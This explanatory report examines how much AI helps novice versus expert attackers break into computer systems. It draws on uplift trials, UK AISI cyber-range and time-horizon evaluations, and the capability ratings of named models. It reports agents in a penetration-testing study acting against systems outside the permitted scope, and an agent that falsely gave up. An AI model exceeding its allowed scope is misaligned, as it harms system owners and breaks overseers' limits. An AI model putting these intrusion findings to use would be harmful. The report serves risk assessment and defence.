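# AI-assisted hacking by expert teams and by untrained people: how far apart they are

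## The two kinds of attacker and the ways to measure the gap

AI-assisted hacking is the use of AI, mostly large language models, to break into computer systems without the owner's permission. At the most expert end, governments and well-funded groups pay specialists to build AI systems for this purpose. At the other end, people with no security training ask a commercial AI product to attack a target. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a similar low-skilled attacker, who revealed his own name in the process and left no sign of having made money.

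Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between expert teams and untrained people. That could be right about some kinds of attack and wrong about others, and knowing how hackers spend their time helps to tell which.

### The stages of an intrusion

To find a target, an intruder first has to learn which machines an organisation exposes to the internet, what software they run, who works there and who might answer the phone. This takes more patience than brilliance, and it used to take many hours.

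The attacker then has to get in, either by fooling a person into handing over access or by exploiting a flaw in software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, says that 32% of the intrusions Mandiant saw in 2025 began with a software flaw, 11% with voice calls to staff and 6% with phishing emails. Exploiting a flaw takes a program, so somebody had to write one or know where to get one. The phone calls required someone who spoke the language and could lie convincingly.

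The first machine an intruder breaks into rarely holds anything valuable, so the intruder collects passwords and administrator's rights and moves from machine to machine until the mail server or the customer database is within reach. Every network is laid out differently, and this part of the job was left to experienced operators. The intruder then has to find the files that matter among a very large number and copy them out. Throughout, the intruder must stay hidden from monitoring software and the staff who watch it, which takes knowledge of how defenders work and often the restraint to do less than one could.

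Someone then has to use what was stolen. A spy agency needs analysts who can read the language and tell which of 100,000 emails matter. A criminal has to negotiate an extortion payment or find a buyer, and collect the money without getting caught.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) estimates what attacks cost before AI. Ten of Google's offensive security experts priced thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. For each stage of an attack, they estimated the days of work and direct expenses that an average Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI tools. The researchers converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least a tenth of the total cost. The stages follow a standard industry scheme, which divides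 "getting in" into smaller steps.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks (of 13) where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious program | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets the program to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Abuses a flaw to make it run | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | Plants lasting access | 3.2% | 2 |
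| Command and control | Steers the planted program from outside | 6.4% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 17.6% | 5 |

Over half the cost went on studying the target and building the tools. This work is mostly reading and programming, which language models are good at. The final stage, in the last row, cost an average of $525,000 per attack, but the average drops to $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. For most of these attacks, the final stage was cheap. The numbers are rough, since they come from one company's experts, with no more than two on any case. They also describe historic attacks, which cost far more than a break-in at a dentist's office.

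### Known flaws and zero-days

A known flaw is a software weakness that is already public, usually with a fix available. Attackers can still use it because many owners install the fix late or never. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that "script kiddies", amateurs who run other people's attack programs, could do nothing with a known flaw until a better programmer had written the code to exploit it. AI can now write that code on request.

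A zero-day is a weakness that the software's maker does not yet know about, so there is no fix to install. Finding one can take months of expert research, and the finder then has to build a reliable way to exploit it and use it before anyone notices. Well-resourced groups can also buy zero-days. In 2023 a Russian broker was offering between $200,000 and $20 million for ways into iPhones and Android phones (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*).

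Google's threat analysts define a zero-day slightly differently, as a flaw that attackers exploited before a fix was public. Using that definition, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025 in *Look What You Made Us Patch*. Where they could tell who was responsible, commercial spyware vendors and their customers accounted for more than traditional state espionage groups did, for the first time since the count began. Financially motivated criminals accounted for nine. So states are not the only attackers who use secret flaws, but most of the others are organised groups with budgets.

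### Models, agents and tests

A general model here means an AI model sold or released for all purposes and used without modification. On its own, a model only produces text. Software called a scaffold makes it an agent by letting it act. The model outputs a step, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and this loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or runs out of tries. Some scaffolds are little more than this loop, while others add memory, special tools and several copies of the model with separate jobs.

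A purpose-built agent is a model with a scaffold that skilled people made for hacking. The untrained person may well have an agent too, since commercial coding products come with a decent scaffold, though not one designed for hacking. Restricted models are those that a developer gives only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with its Mythos Preview in 2026.

Uplift is how much better someone does with AI than the same kind of person does without it. A professional who breaks into a bank with an AI's help has had no uplift if he would have got in just as fast alone. The cleanest way to measure uplift is to give AI to a random half of a group and compare the two halves, as Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) did in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", where people can do things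 they previously couldn't, from "throughput uplift", where they do more of the same, faster. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the extra harm an attacker caused thanks to AI, in speed, scale and depth. That is closer to what people worry about but much harder to check, because nobody can watch the same attacker work without AI.

Most of the other evidence comes from two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag challenge, participants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Success is easy to score, but the task usually involves one small system that nobody is defending. A cyber range is a simulated network where participants can rehearse a whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses a range that imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute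 estimates would take a human expert 14 hours. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives about 20 hours for a 32-step attack on a corporate network, so these human baselines are best read as loose estimates.

### From one amateur to a thousand experts

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a useful RAND scale for attackers. The scale grades operations, so one government can appear at several levels.

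- One person with a little professional knowledge, several days and up to $1,000.
- One broadly capable person with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some infrastructure of their own.
- Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. Many famous criminal groups belong here.
- A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications. The top nations can each run more than 100 of these operations a year.
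- A thousand people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, with years to work, up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. Only a handful of top-priority operations get this.

A novice, meaning a person without security training, starts at the bottom of the lowest level or somewhat below it. Attackers at the top have a million times as much money, along with secret flaws, in-house agents and people who know how to use both. In a May 2025 assessment looking ahead to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that in the near term only highly capable states would have the investment, training data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to rely on commercial and open models.

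Many real cases involve neither expert teams nor untrained people. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions two Chinese undergraduates whose automated search turned up more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, and a lone hacktivist. The students were not novices, but they were not a billion-dollar operation either. Counting cases like theirs as amateur makes AI seem to have removed the need for expertise, while counting them as expert makes it seem to have changed little.

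People in the middle also trade with each other, which makes individual skill matter less. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass the access on to others who carry out the extortion. Kutscher found that the median time between first access and hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now plants the second group's tools as it breaks in. Expensive tools also spread to less skilled attackers. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* describes a spy-grade iPhone hacking kit, Coruna, that a commercial surveillance operation, state-linked spies and ordinary cybercriminals have all used.

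### Six measures

"Better at hacking" can mean at least six different things:

1. success against hardened targets, that is, systems whose owners patch, monitor and actively defend them;
2. finding zero-days;
3. the number of victims;
4. the cost per victim;
5. staying undetected;
6. turning access into intelligence or money.

Hardened targets need a separate measure because a defender changes the result so much. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended ranges. When the researchers added an AI defender, it contained the attack completely in one scenario, with none of the 15 machines lost. In another, it tripled the time the attack took and cut the number of captured machines by 45%. An agent's success on an undefended network therefore may not predict how it would do against a defended target such as a bank.

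Skill at finding zero-days overlaps with this, since a secret flaw is a good way past a well-patched system, but an attacker can have one without the other. A rich team can buy flaws instead of finding them, and a student who finds one can have no idea how to get from there to a ministry's files.

The number of victims and the cost of each are mostly about labour. Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes the old assumption as "attacker scarcity": serious attacks took rare expertise and a lot of time, so there were only so many targets anyone could get round to. The economics are simple enough. An attack for profit is worth trying when

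chance of success × payoff > cost of the attempt.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can make it profitable to attack the "long tail" of niche and custom systems, which attackers used to ignore because each one needed so much manual work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful attack on a small firm yields $5,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds, so each attempt is worth $500 on average. The attempt isn't worth making if it takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, but it is if an agent can make it for $20. Intelligence services care less about this calculation. One that spends $10 million on a single foreign ministry may consider the money well spent despite the high cost per victim.

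How long an intruder goes undetected is a better sign of whether they are a spy or a criminal than of how skilled they are. In Mandiant's figures for 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. With one espionage tool, the time was nearly 400 days. A standard policy is to keep activity logs for only 90 days, so the victims could no longer see how the intruder had got in.

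AI agents seem comparatively weak at avoiding detection. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the NCSC noted in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also left warning signals when they faced defences. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, thinks this weakness is fundamental and that AI should help defenders more, because it excels at detection and struggles with deception. That may be true, but noise in a test reflects how an agent behaves when left to itself. An expert who knows what defenders look for can correct some of it, while a novice would not know that it needed correcting.

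An attacker can succeed at everything else and still fail to turn access into something of value. AI helps with part of this. In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that attackers would use AI to summarise the material they could reach and pick out what was valuable. Knowing which secrets a government would act on, or getting a company to pay, is a different kind of problem from summarising.

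### Floor and ceiling

Since the six measures depend on different things, the same improvement in models can close the gap on one and widen it on another. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that better agents take a novice from 0 to 70 successful break-ins per 100 badly patched small firms, and a professional team from 90 to 98. The gap shrinks from 90 to 28. Suppose the same agents take the novice from no zero-days a year to one, and the team from five to fifty. That gap grows from 5 to 49. (As a ratio it has shrunk, from infinity to fifty to one, so even the arithmetic needs care.)

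The team in the first example could hardly have improved more, because the scale stops at 100. Tests also have a maximum score. Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag challenges may be near saturation, the point where models solve practically all of them. Once a novice's agent and a government's agent both get full marks, the test can't measure the gap between them, however large it is.

AI can raise the floor, so that the least skilled people can do more than before, or raise the ceiling, so that the best teams can. The floor affects how many people can attack an ordinary company, while the ceiling affects what a well-defended company has to be ready for. Both can rise at once, and whether the gap widens or narrows depends on which rises faster.

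The NCSC's 2024 assessment predicted how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack up to 2025. In deceiving people and stealing passwords, it predicted that the least skilled would gain most, though "from low base". In building malware and exploits, it predicted moderate gains for the least skilled, a realistic possibility of gains for the most capable states, and minimal gains for the capable groups in between. In spreading through a network, it predicted almost no gains, and none for the least skilled. That last forecast now looks too low, since the agents in *AgentCyberRange* can already make progress through simulated company networks, although they struggle with long chains of steps once inside.

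The same assessment said that capable groups would almost certainly sell their AI tools to anyone willing to pay. If so, novices will be able to buy tools that do some of what only the best teams could do a few years earlier, even if the novices' own skills have not improved.

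## A controlled trial of novices, and the same challenges given to agents

UK AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran the experiment between September 2025 and January 2026 and published it in May 2026. The 157 participants were randomly split into two halves, only one of which got AI, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance.

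Participants in the AI half used leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves and report the results back. Participants had eight hours.

Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of questions that leads through a whole attack. The chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND grouped people by skill and compared those with and without AI at each level. The main results separate novices from "technical participants", some of whom had a cybersecurity background. RAND studied attackers below expert level, so even the technical group can't represent a government team.

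AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The gains in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant.

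The speed figures also include only people who finished. If AI helps some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they will probably be slow and lower the AI group's average speed, while the novices who finish unaided will be unusually able. In that case, AI speeds up any given novice by more than 2.2 times. But where few people finish, a handful of quick ones can also make the gain look bigger than it is.

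AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift: the AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both, but didn't make them better at every step. An attacker who would have quit after ten minutes may now keep trying for a day, and the researchers advise companies to expect more persistent attackers.

The models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, and someone using a model that never refused might have gained more.

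### Why 18 points may be noise

Even an 18-point gain might be due to chance, because the groups were small. If the 157 people were split evenly into novices and technical participants, with and without AI, each group would have about 40 people. The calculation below uses 40 as an illustration, not as RAND's actual group size.

If a share p₁ of the people with AI finish, and a share p₂ of those without, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

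1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/40 + p₂(1 − p₂)/40 ).

The margin of error is widest when about half of each group finishes, at 1.96 × √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40), or about 22 points. An observed gain of 18 points is then compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. That range includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant.

The margin also depends on how hard the task is. If 10% of novices finished without AI and 28% with it, the margin would be about 17 points, and the same 18-point gain would be barely significant.

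The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. Novices gained 13 points more, but that figure is a difference between two differences, each with its own error. With 40 people per group, its margin of error is up to 31 points. Aguirre and colleagues say the pattern "may be indicative" of skill-levelling, in which AI helps the least skilled people most, and the data support little more than that.

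To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points, a trial would need about 120 people per group if roughly half of them finish, or 480 people for two skill levels. So RAND's result rules out an enormous effect on the easiest chain but not a moderate one, and it doesn't show that chatbots were useless to novices. The harder chains had too few successes to compare, and the more informative finding is that people with the best chatbots of 2025 still couldn't do them.

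### Other studies of novices

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might try. In some attempts they had code written by a mid-2025 model, and in others they had only the internet. The study measured how many steps people completed rather than whether they finished, which yields more information from a small group. With the code, people got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). The difference is statistically significant, but the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to nearly two steps.

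A second analysis of the same data, which combined the results task by task, found no statistically significant difference. It estimated that a random person with the code would beat a random person without it 59% of the time (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% means no difference. The code group did better on seven of the eight tasks, and the researchers reasonably attribute the lack of significance to the small number of tasks.

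Che and colleagues also found that the weaker performers gained most. Among people who completed tasks both ways, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain may be chance, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time, whatever help they get.

The clearest sign that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts comes from a more specific skill, reading compiled software to work out what it does. Attackers and defenders both need this when they don't have the original code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people two practice programs each, with a language model available for one of them, chosen at random. The researchers scored each person's written explanation out of eight and divided by the minutes taken. The model nearly doubled the novices' rate, from 0.04 to 0.07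 points a minute, while the experts' rate didn't change significantly. The assisted novices were statistically indistinguishable from the experts.

But these novices had two years of experience on average, compared with six for the experts. The models, from 2024 and 2025, did better than people only on functions that implemented standard, publicly documented algorithms. They correctly named 85% of these, compared with 66% for humans. Experts probably recognise standard algorithms on sight, which would explain why the models mostly helped the novices.

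All this evidence agrees with RAND's trial. Chatbots and coding assistants from 2024 and 2025 probably helped less skilled people modestly overall and more on particular sub-tasks, but none of the evidence seems to show beginners suddenly becoming capable intruders.

### The same challenges, given to agents

In June 2026 Sperisen and colleagues, a RAND team that overlapped with the trial's, published a second study. They gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the model usage cost less than $20 in total.

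The researchers gave the agent simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process hung. Participants in the trial had spent up to eight hours on these challenges and had mostly failed at the harder ones. The attacks used an agent on public sale and didn't need Mythos Preview, the restricted Anthropic model that had received most of the attention in early 2026.

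In at least one run, a model found and used progress that a different model had made earlier, so that run took less time and money than a fresh start would have. Sperisen and colleagues point out that the same thing could happen outside a test. If a company cleans up only part of a break-in, the next intruder's agent may find some of the work of getting in already done, and investigators will have trouble telling the two attackers apart.

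The follow-up was also a demonstration on a few challenges, with no human comparison group. It shows that the agent could do these tasks, but not why the trial's participants couldn't, because three things had changed at once: the models were newer, an agent had replaced the chatbot, and people did almost none of the work.

### What made the difference

A live hacking contest helps separate these explanations. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 entrants in a 24-hour university event with 17 new capture-the-flag challenges. About half had little or no knowledge of the subject. Entrants could use three Claude models through an AI assistant the researchers built. The researchers then ran the same models as agents on the same challenges.

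Newer and stronger models solved more challenges. In Claude Code, Haiku 3.5 solved 3 of the 17, Opus 4.1 solved 8 and Sonnet 4.5 solved 11. Even the best scaffold solved few challenges with a weak model.

But newer models can't be the whole explanation, because one of those models, Opus 4.1, was also available in RAND's trial, where people using chatbots achieved little. Opus 4.1 did much more when run as an agent in the contest, scoring 4,300 points in the best of the four scaffolds, which would have put it fifth among the human teams. Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 in that scaffold, enough for second place, in about four hours of running time and for under $100.

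The way entrants used the AI may help explain why they got so little out of a capable model. According to Tang and colleagues, they had expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but under time pressure they mostly pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. When the AI suggested a command, they typically ran it and sent back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The expert who wrote the challenges thought such users were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. An agent does the same job faster and passes on error messages in full.

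This went worse for people who knew less. Of those with little knowledge of either hacking or AI, 85% solved at most one challenge. Some repeatedly asked the AI to solve the whole challenge again, without giving it new information, in the hope of a better answer. People practised with AI succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to it, compared with 27% for those who weren't. Most entrants who knew AI well but hacking poorly still got middling or high scores, so at least part of what RAND's novices lacked may have been skill with chatbots.

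This was not a randomised experiment, and no group worked without AI. The agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a bigger budget each time, and picking the best of twelve combinations of model and scaffold inflates the result. The contest also can't fully separate the effect of using an agent instead of a chatbot from the effect of removing the human, because an agent mostly automates what the chatbot's user had to do.

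The same pattern has turned up in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had several language models with novices who had only the internet, on computer-based tasks lasting up to 13 hours. The models helped a lot, and on several tests the assisted novices beat experts. But they often did worse than the models alone, possibly because they couldn't always tell good answers from bad ones and sometimes overruled the good ones.

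Whether a human helps or hinders an agent depends on the human. After the contest, Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the best agent to return to the five challenges it had failed. With a few hints and some practical help from the developers, the agent solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it in first place.

A November 2026 experiment, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues), tested this on a larger scale with 40 people who had done penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers matched them into 20 pairs by experience and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

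| | People alone (20) | People with the agent (20) | Agent alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 3 | 13 | No |
| Acted against systems outside the permitted scope | 2 | 15 | Yes |

The person with the agent got the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the agent made no difference, each pair would be a coin toss, and a result that lopsided would come up about four times in 10,000. A small trial can produce a clear result when the effect is large and people are well matched. RAND's problem was partly that the effect of 2025 chatbots was small.

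Working alone, the agent scored more points than the average person who had its help, but it never got past the outer part of the network. Of the 20 people using the same agent, 13 did. Yu and colleagues describe two participants whose agent reported that it had run out of options. One told it to search more widely, and it found another way in. The other believed it and stopped. A third participant moved the agent from a target where it had stalled to one that led into the internal network. When the agent worked alone, it stayed on the target that led nowhere.

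These interventions required little typing, but participants needed experience to judge whether an approach couldn't work or the AI had just abandoned it too soon. All but two of the participants had more than basic practical experience, so we can't tell from the study how often a novice would make the same judgment.

This result makes skill-levelling look less like a general rule. Experts gained almost nothing from AI in Basque and colleagues' study, while experienced people here more than doubled their scores. The tools had improved a great deal between the two studies, which may explain most of the difference. The tasks also differed. The earlier study's software-reading exercise had a fixed list of things to find, many of which experts could find unaided, whereas a skilled person can improve much more when working on a whole network. People could also do well on the network without AI,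 and the highest individual score, 158, went to someone who had none.

### Whether novices can do it now

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve their challenges without security expertise. They add that it is "reasonable to assume" that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". But no novices took part in the follow-up.

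The inference is strong for the challenges themselves. The model's response doesn't depend on who types the prompt, so if the prompts contained no expertise and the humans did little more than deal with hung processes, a novice who typed the same words should get much the same result. The $20 cost is also trivial, at a fiftieth of the $1,000 budget for the lowest level of RAND's scale of attackers.

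A novice might not type the same words, though. The researchers knew that the challenges could be solved and what a solution looked like, and they could tell a hung agent from a slow one. In the university contest, 91% of the refusals and similar safety errors occurred in the logs of people with little experience of AI, so the same model may produce more of these errors for a beginner. Beginners may also interrupt an agent that is making progress, or let one keep repeating itself. RAND itself mentions installation as an obstacle for non-technical people, though a shrinking one because chatbots can talk them through it.

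*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one student who had never hacked before through almost a year of using Cybersecurity AI, an open-source agent framework built for hacking. The agent made it easier to start by giving her an overview of the problem and some structure for tackling it, which resembles the "onboarding" in RAND's trial. It also raised problems of trust and dependence. This is direct evidence, but from a single case, and the student was one of the researchers. She also already had about six years of vocational experience in running and engineering computer systems.

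Generalizing from the challenges to real systems is harder. RAND's practice systems were vulnerable by design, and nobody was defending them. A novice who attacks a real company has to choose a target that the agent can break into, without knowing whether one exists. Yu and colleagues' simulated company was closer to these conditions, and there the agent didn't reach the internal network without help from an experienced person. That was one run with one model, and a stronger model might have managed it. UK AISI's tests on cyber ranges give a better idea of how far agents get alone.

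Straying onto other systems is another problem for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. In Yu and colleagues' study, the 20 people with the agent made 505 attempts against systems that were off limits, while the 20 without it made 8. Four people made most of the 505 attempts, but such attempts were common in the group. They break the rules of a penetration test. A criminal wouldn't care about those rules, but probing machines at random can easily set off an alarm.

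Most of these objections don't undermine RAND's narrower claim about unpatched systems. A neglected server may have nobody monitoring it, and an attacker who doesn't mind which server they get into can try many. At least one low-skilled person has already broken into real companies with commercial AI agents. But the follow-up doesn't show how many novices would succeed, or how often, and it provides no evidence about hardened targets.

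The direct test would be to repeat the trial with novices, give half of them a current agent, and run the agent alone on the same challenges. Comparing the two halves would show the uplift, and comparing the assisted novices with the agent alone would show whether novices improve or worsen its results. Measuring the uplift might not take 480 people this time. If nine out of ten novices finished with the agent and one out of ten without it, twenty people would be enough, because a gap that wide would occur by chance only about once in a thousand trials.

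## Tests of models alone, and how long a lead lasts

UK AISI also tests models with no human help after the first instructions. This is close to a novice's situation, since someone without training can do little more than give the model the task. A skilled team can build a better scaffold and step in when the agent gets stuck, so the results are more like a minimum for what they can achieve.

### The cyber time horizon

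UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* mainly measures models by their cyber time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. The institute timed experts on over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It then estimated each model's time horizon from the model's success rates across all the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

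Each attempt is capped at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and the models work in a simple scaffold. Both choices lower the figure. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, and recent models were still improving when they reached that limit. A better scaffold can also improve results a great deal. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the consultancy Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 15th of 18 models, then gave it a scaffold built for attacks and found that it rivalled Mythos.

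UK AISI keeps the cap because without it the newest models would solve nearly every task, and their success would not fall to 80% at any task length. The capped horizon is therefore useful for comparing models over time, but it understates what a well-funded attacker could get from any of them.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. If a horizon starts at T₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

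T = T₀ × 2^(t/d).

Starting from 16 minutes, a year of progress gives 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes, if the doubling time is 8 months, and 16 × 2^(12/4.7), or about 94 minutes, if it is 4.7 months. After two years the figures are about two hours and nine hours, so correcting the doubling time by about three months makes a large difference within two years.

The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering.

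Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks that take experts eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the institute removed the cap. At the faster rate, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours should take 23 months, but Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5. That comparison exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model of its day. The suite also has only six tasks this long, and the longest takes an expert only 12 hours, so it can't show where these models would start to fail.

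### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

UK AISI uses two cyber ranges to test models on whole attacks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take 20 hours of expert work. The other, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

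| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete either of the two ranges, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". Its first version completed an average of 22 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. That version got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections of "Cooling Tower", so its failure there is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

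Mythos Preview improved between its two versions without a new model release. With only ten attempts, though, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the table is not enough to tell whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at "The Last Ones". The two were nearly level on the institute's expert-level exercises, with GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

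Both ranges are easier than most real targets. They are small and contain planted weaknesses, and the model starts with access to the network. Nobody is defending them, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

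### A harder range

The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. It follows many standard defensive practices, and the builders did not deliberately leave a way through. They expected it to stay difficult for a long time. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

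GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, only about two months older, needed 42.6 hours and $429. The institute also saw the models treat the network as an open research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen before on its ranges.

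But Zero Energy was not fully hardened. It had automated security controls but no security team, so the result can't show whether the models would have escaped detection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than the builders intended. The models still had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold. The network also had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer people to trick. In the next version, UK AISI plans to test breaking in separately from moving through the network.

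There is less evidence on live defence. The mixed results in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* suggest that the outcome against a real security team depends a lot on the network and on who is monitoring it.

Another outside test found a large improvement, though most of the challenges remained unsolved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

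OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk framework. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. UK AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating, particularly on the second condition. It evidently counts a target as hardened even without a team of active defenders.

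At $168 a run, an attacker at the lowest level of RAND's scale could afford five typical successes on Zero Energy. A novice could afford them too, but the models' cyber safeguards might prevent the attack. UK AISI tested the models with those safeguards switched off, whereas the public gets them with the safeguards on.

### How long restricted ability stays restricted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because attackers could use it to find zero-days. It gave access through Project Glasswing to large technology, security and financial companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that maintain critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. This was meant to give defenders time to fix their software first. Intelligence agencies have also used restricted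 models.

Anthropic had little lead over OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.5 the same month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports UK AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. If that is right, any company that builds a good enough coding agent will also have built a good hacking agent.

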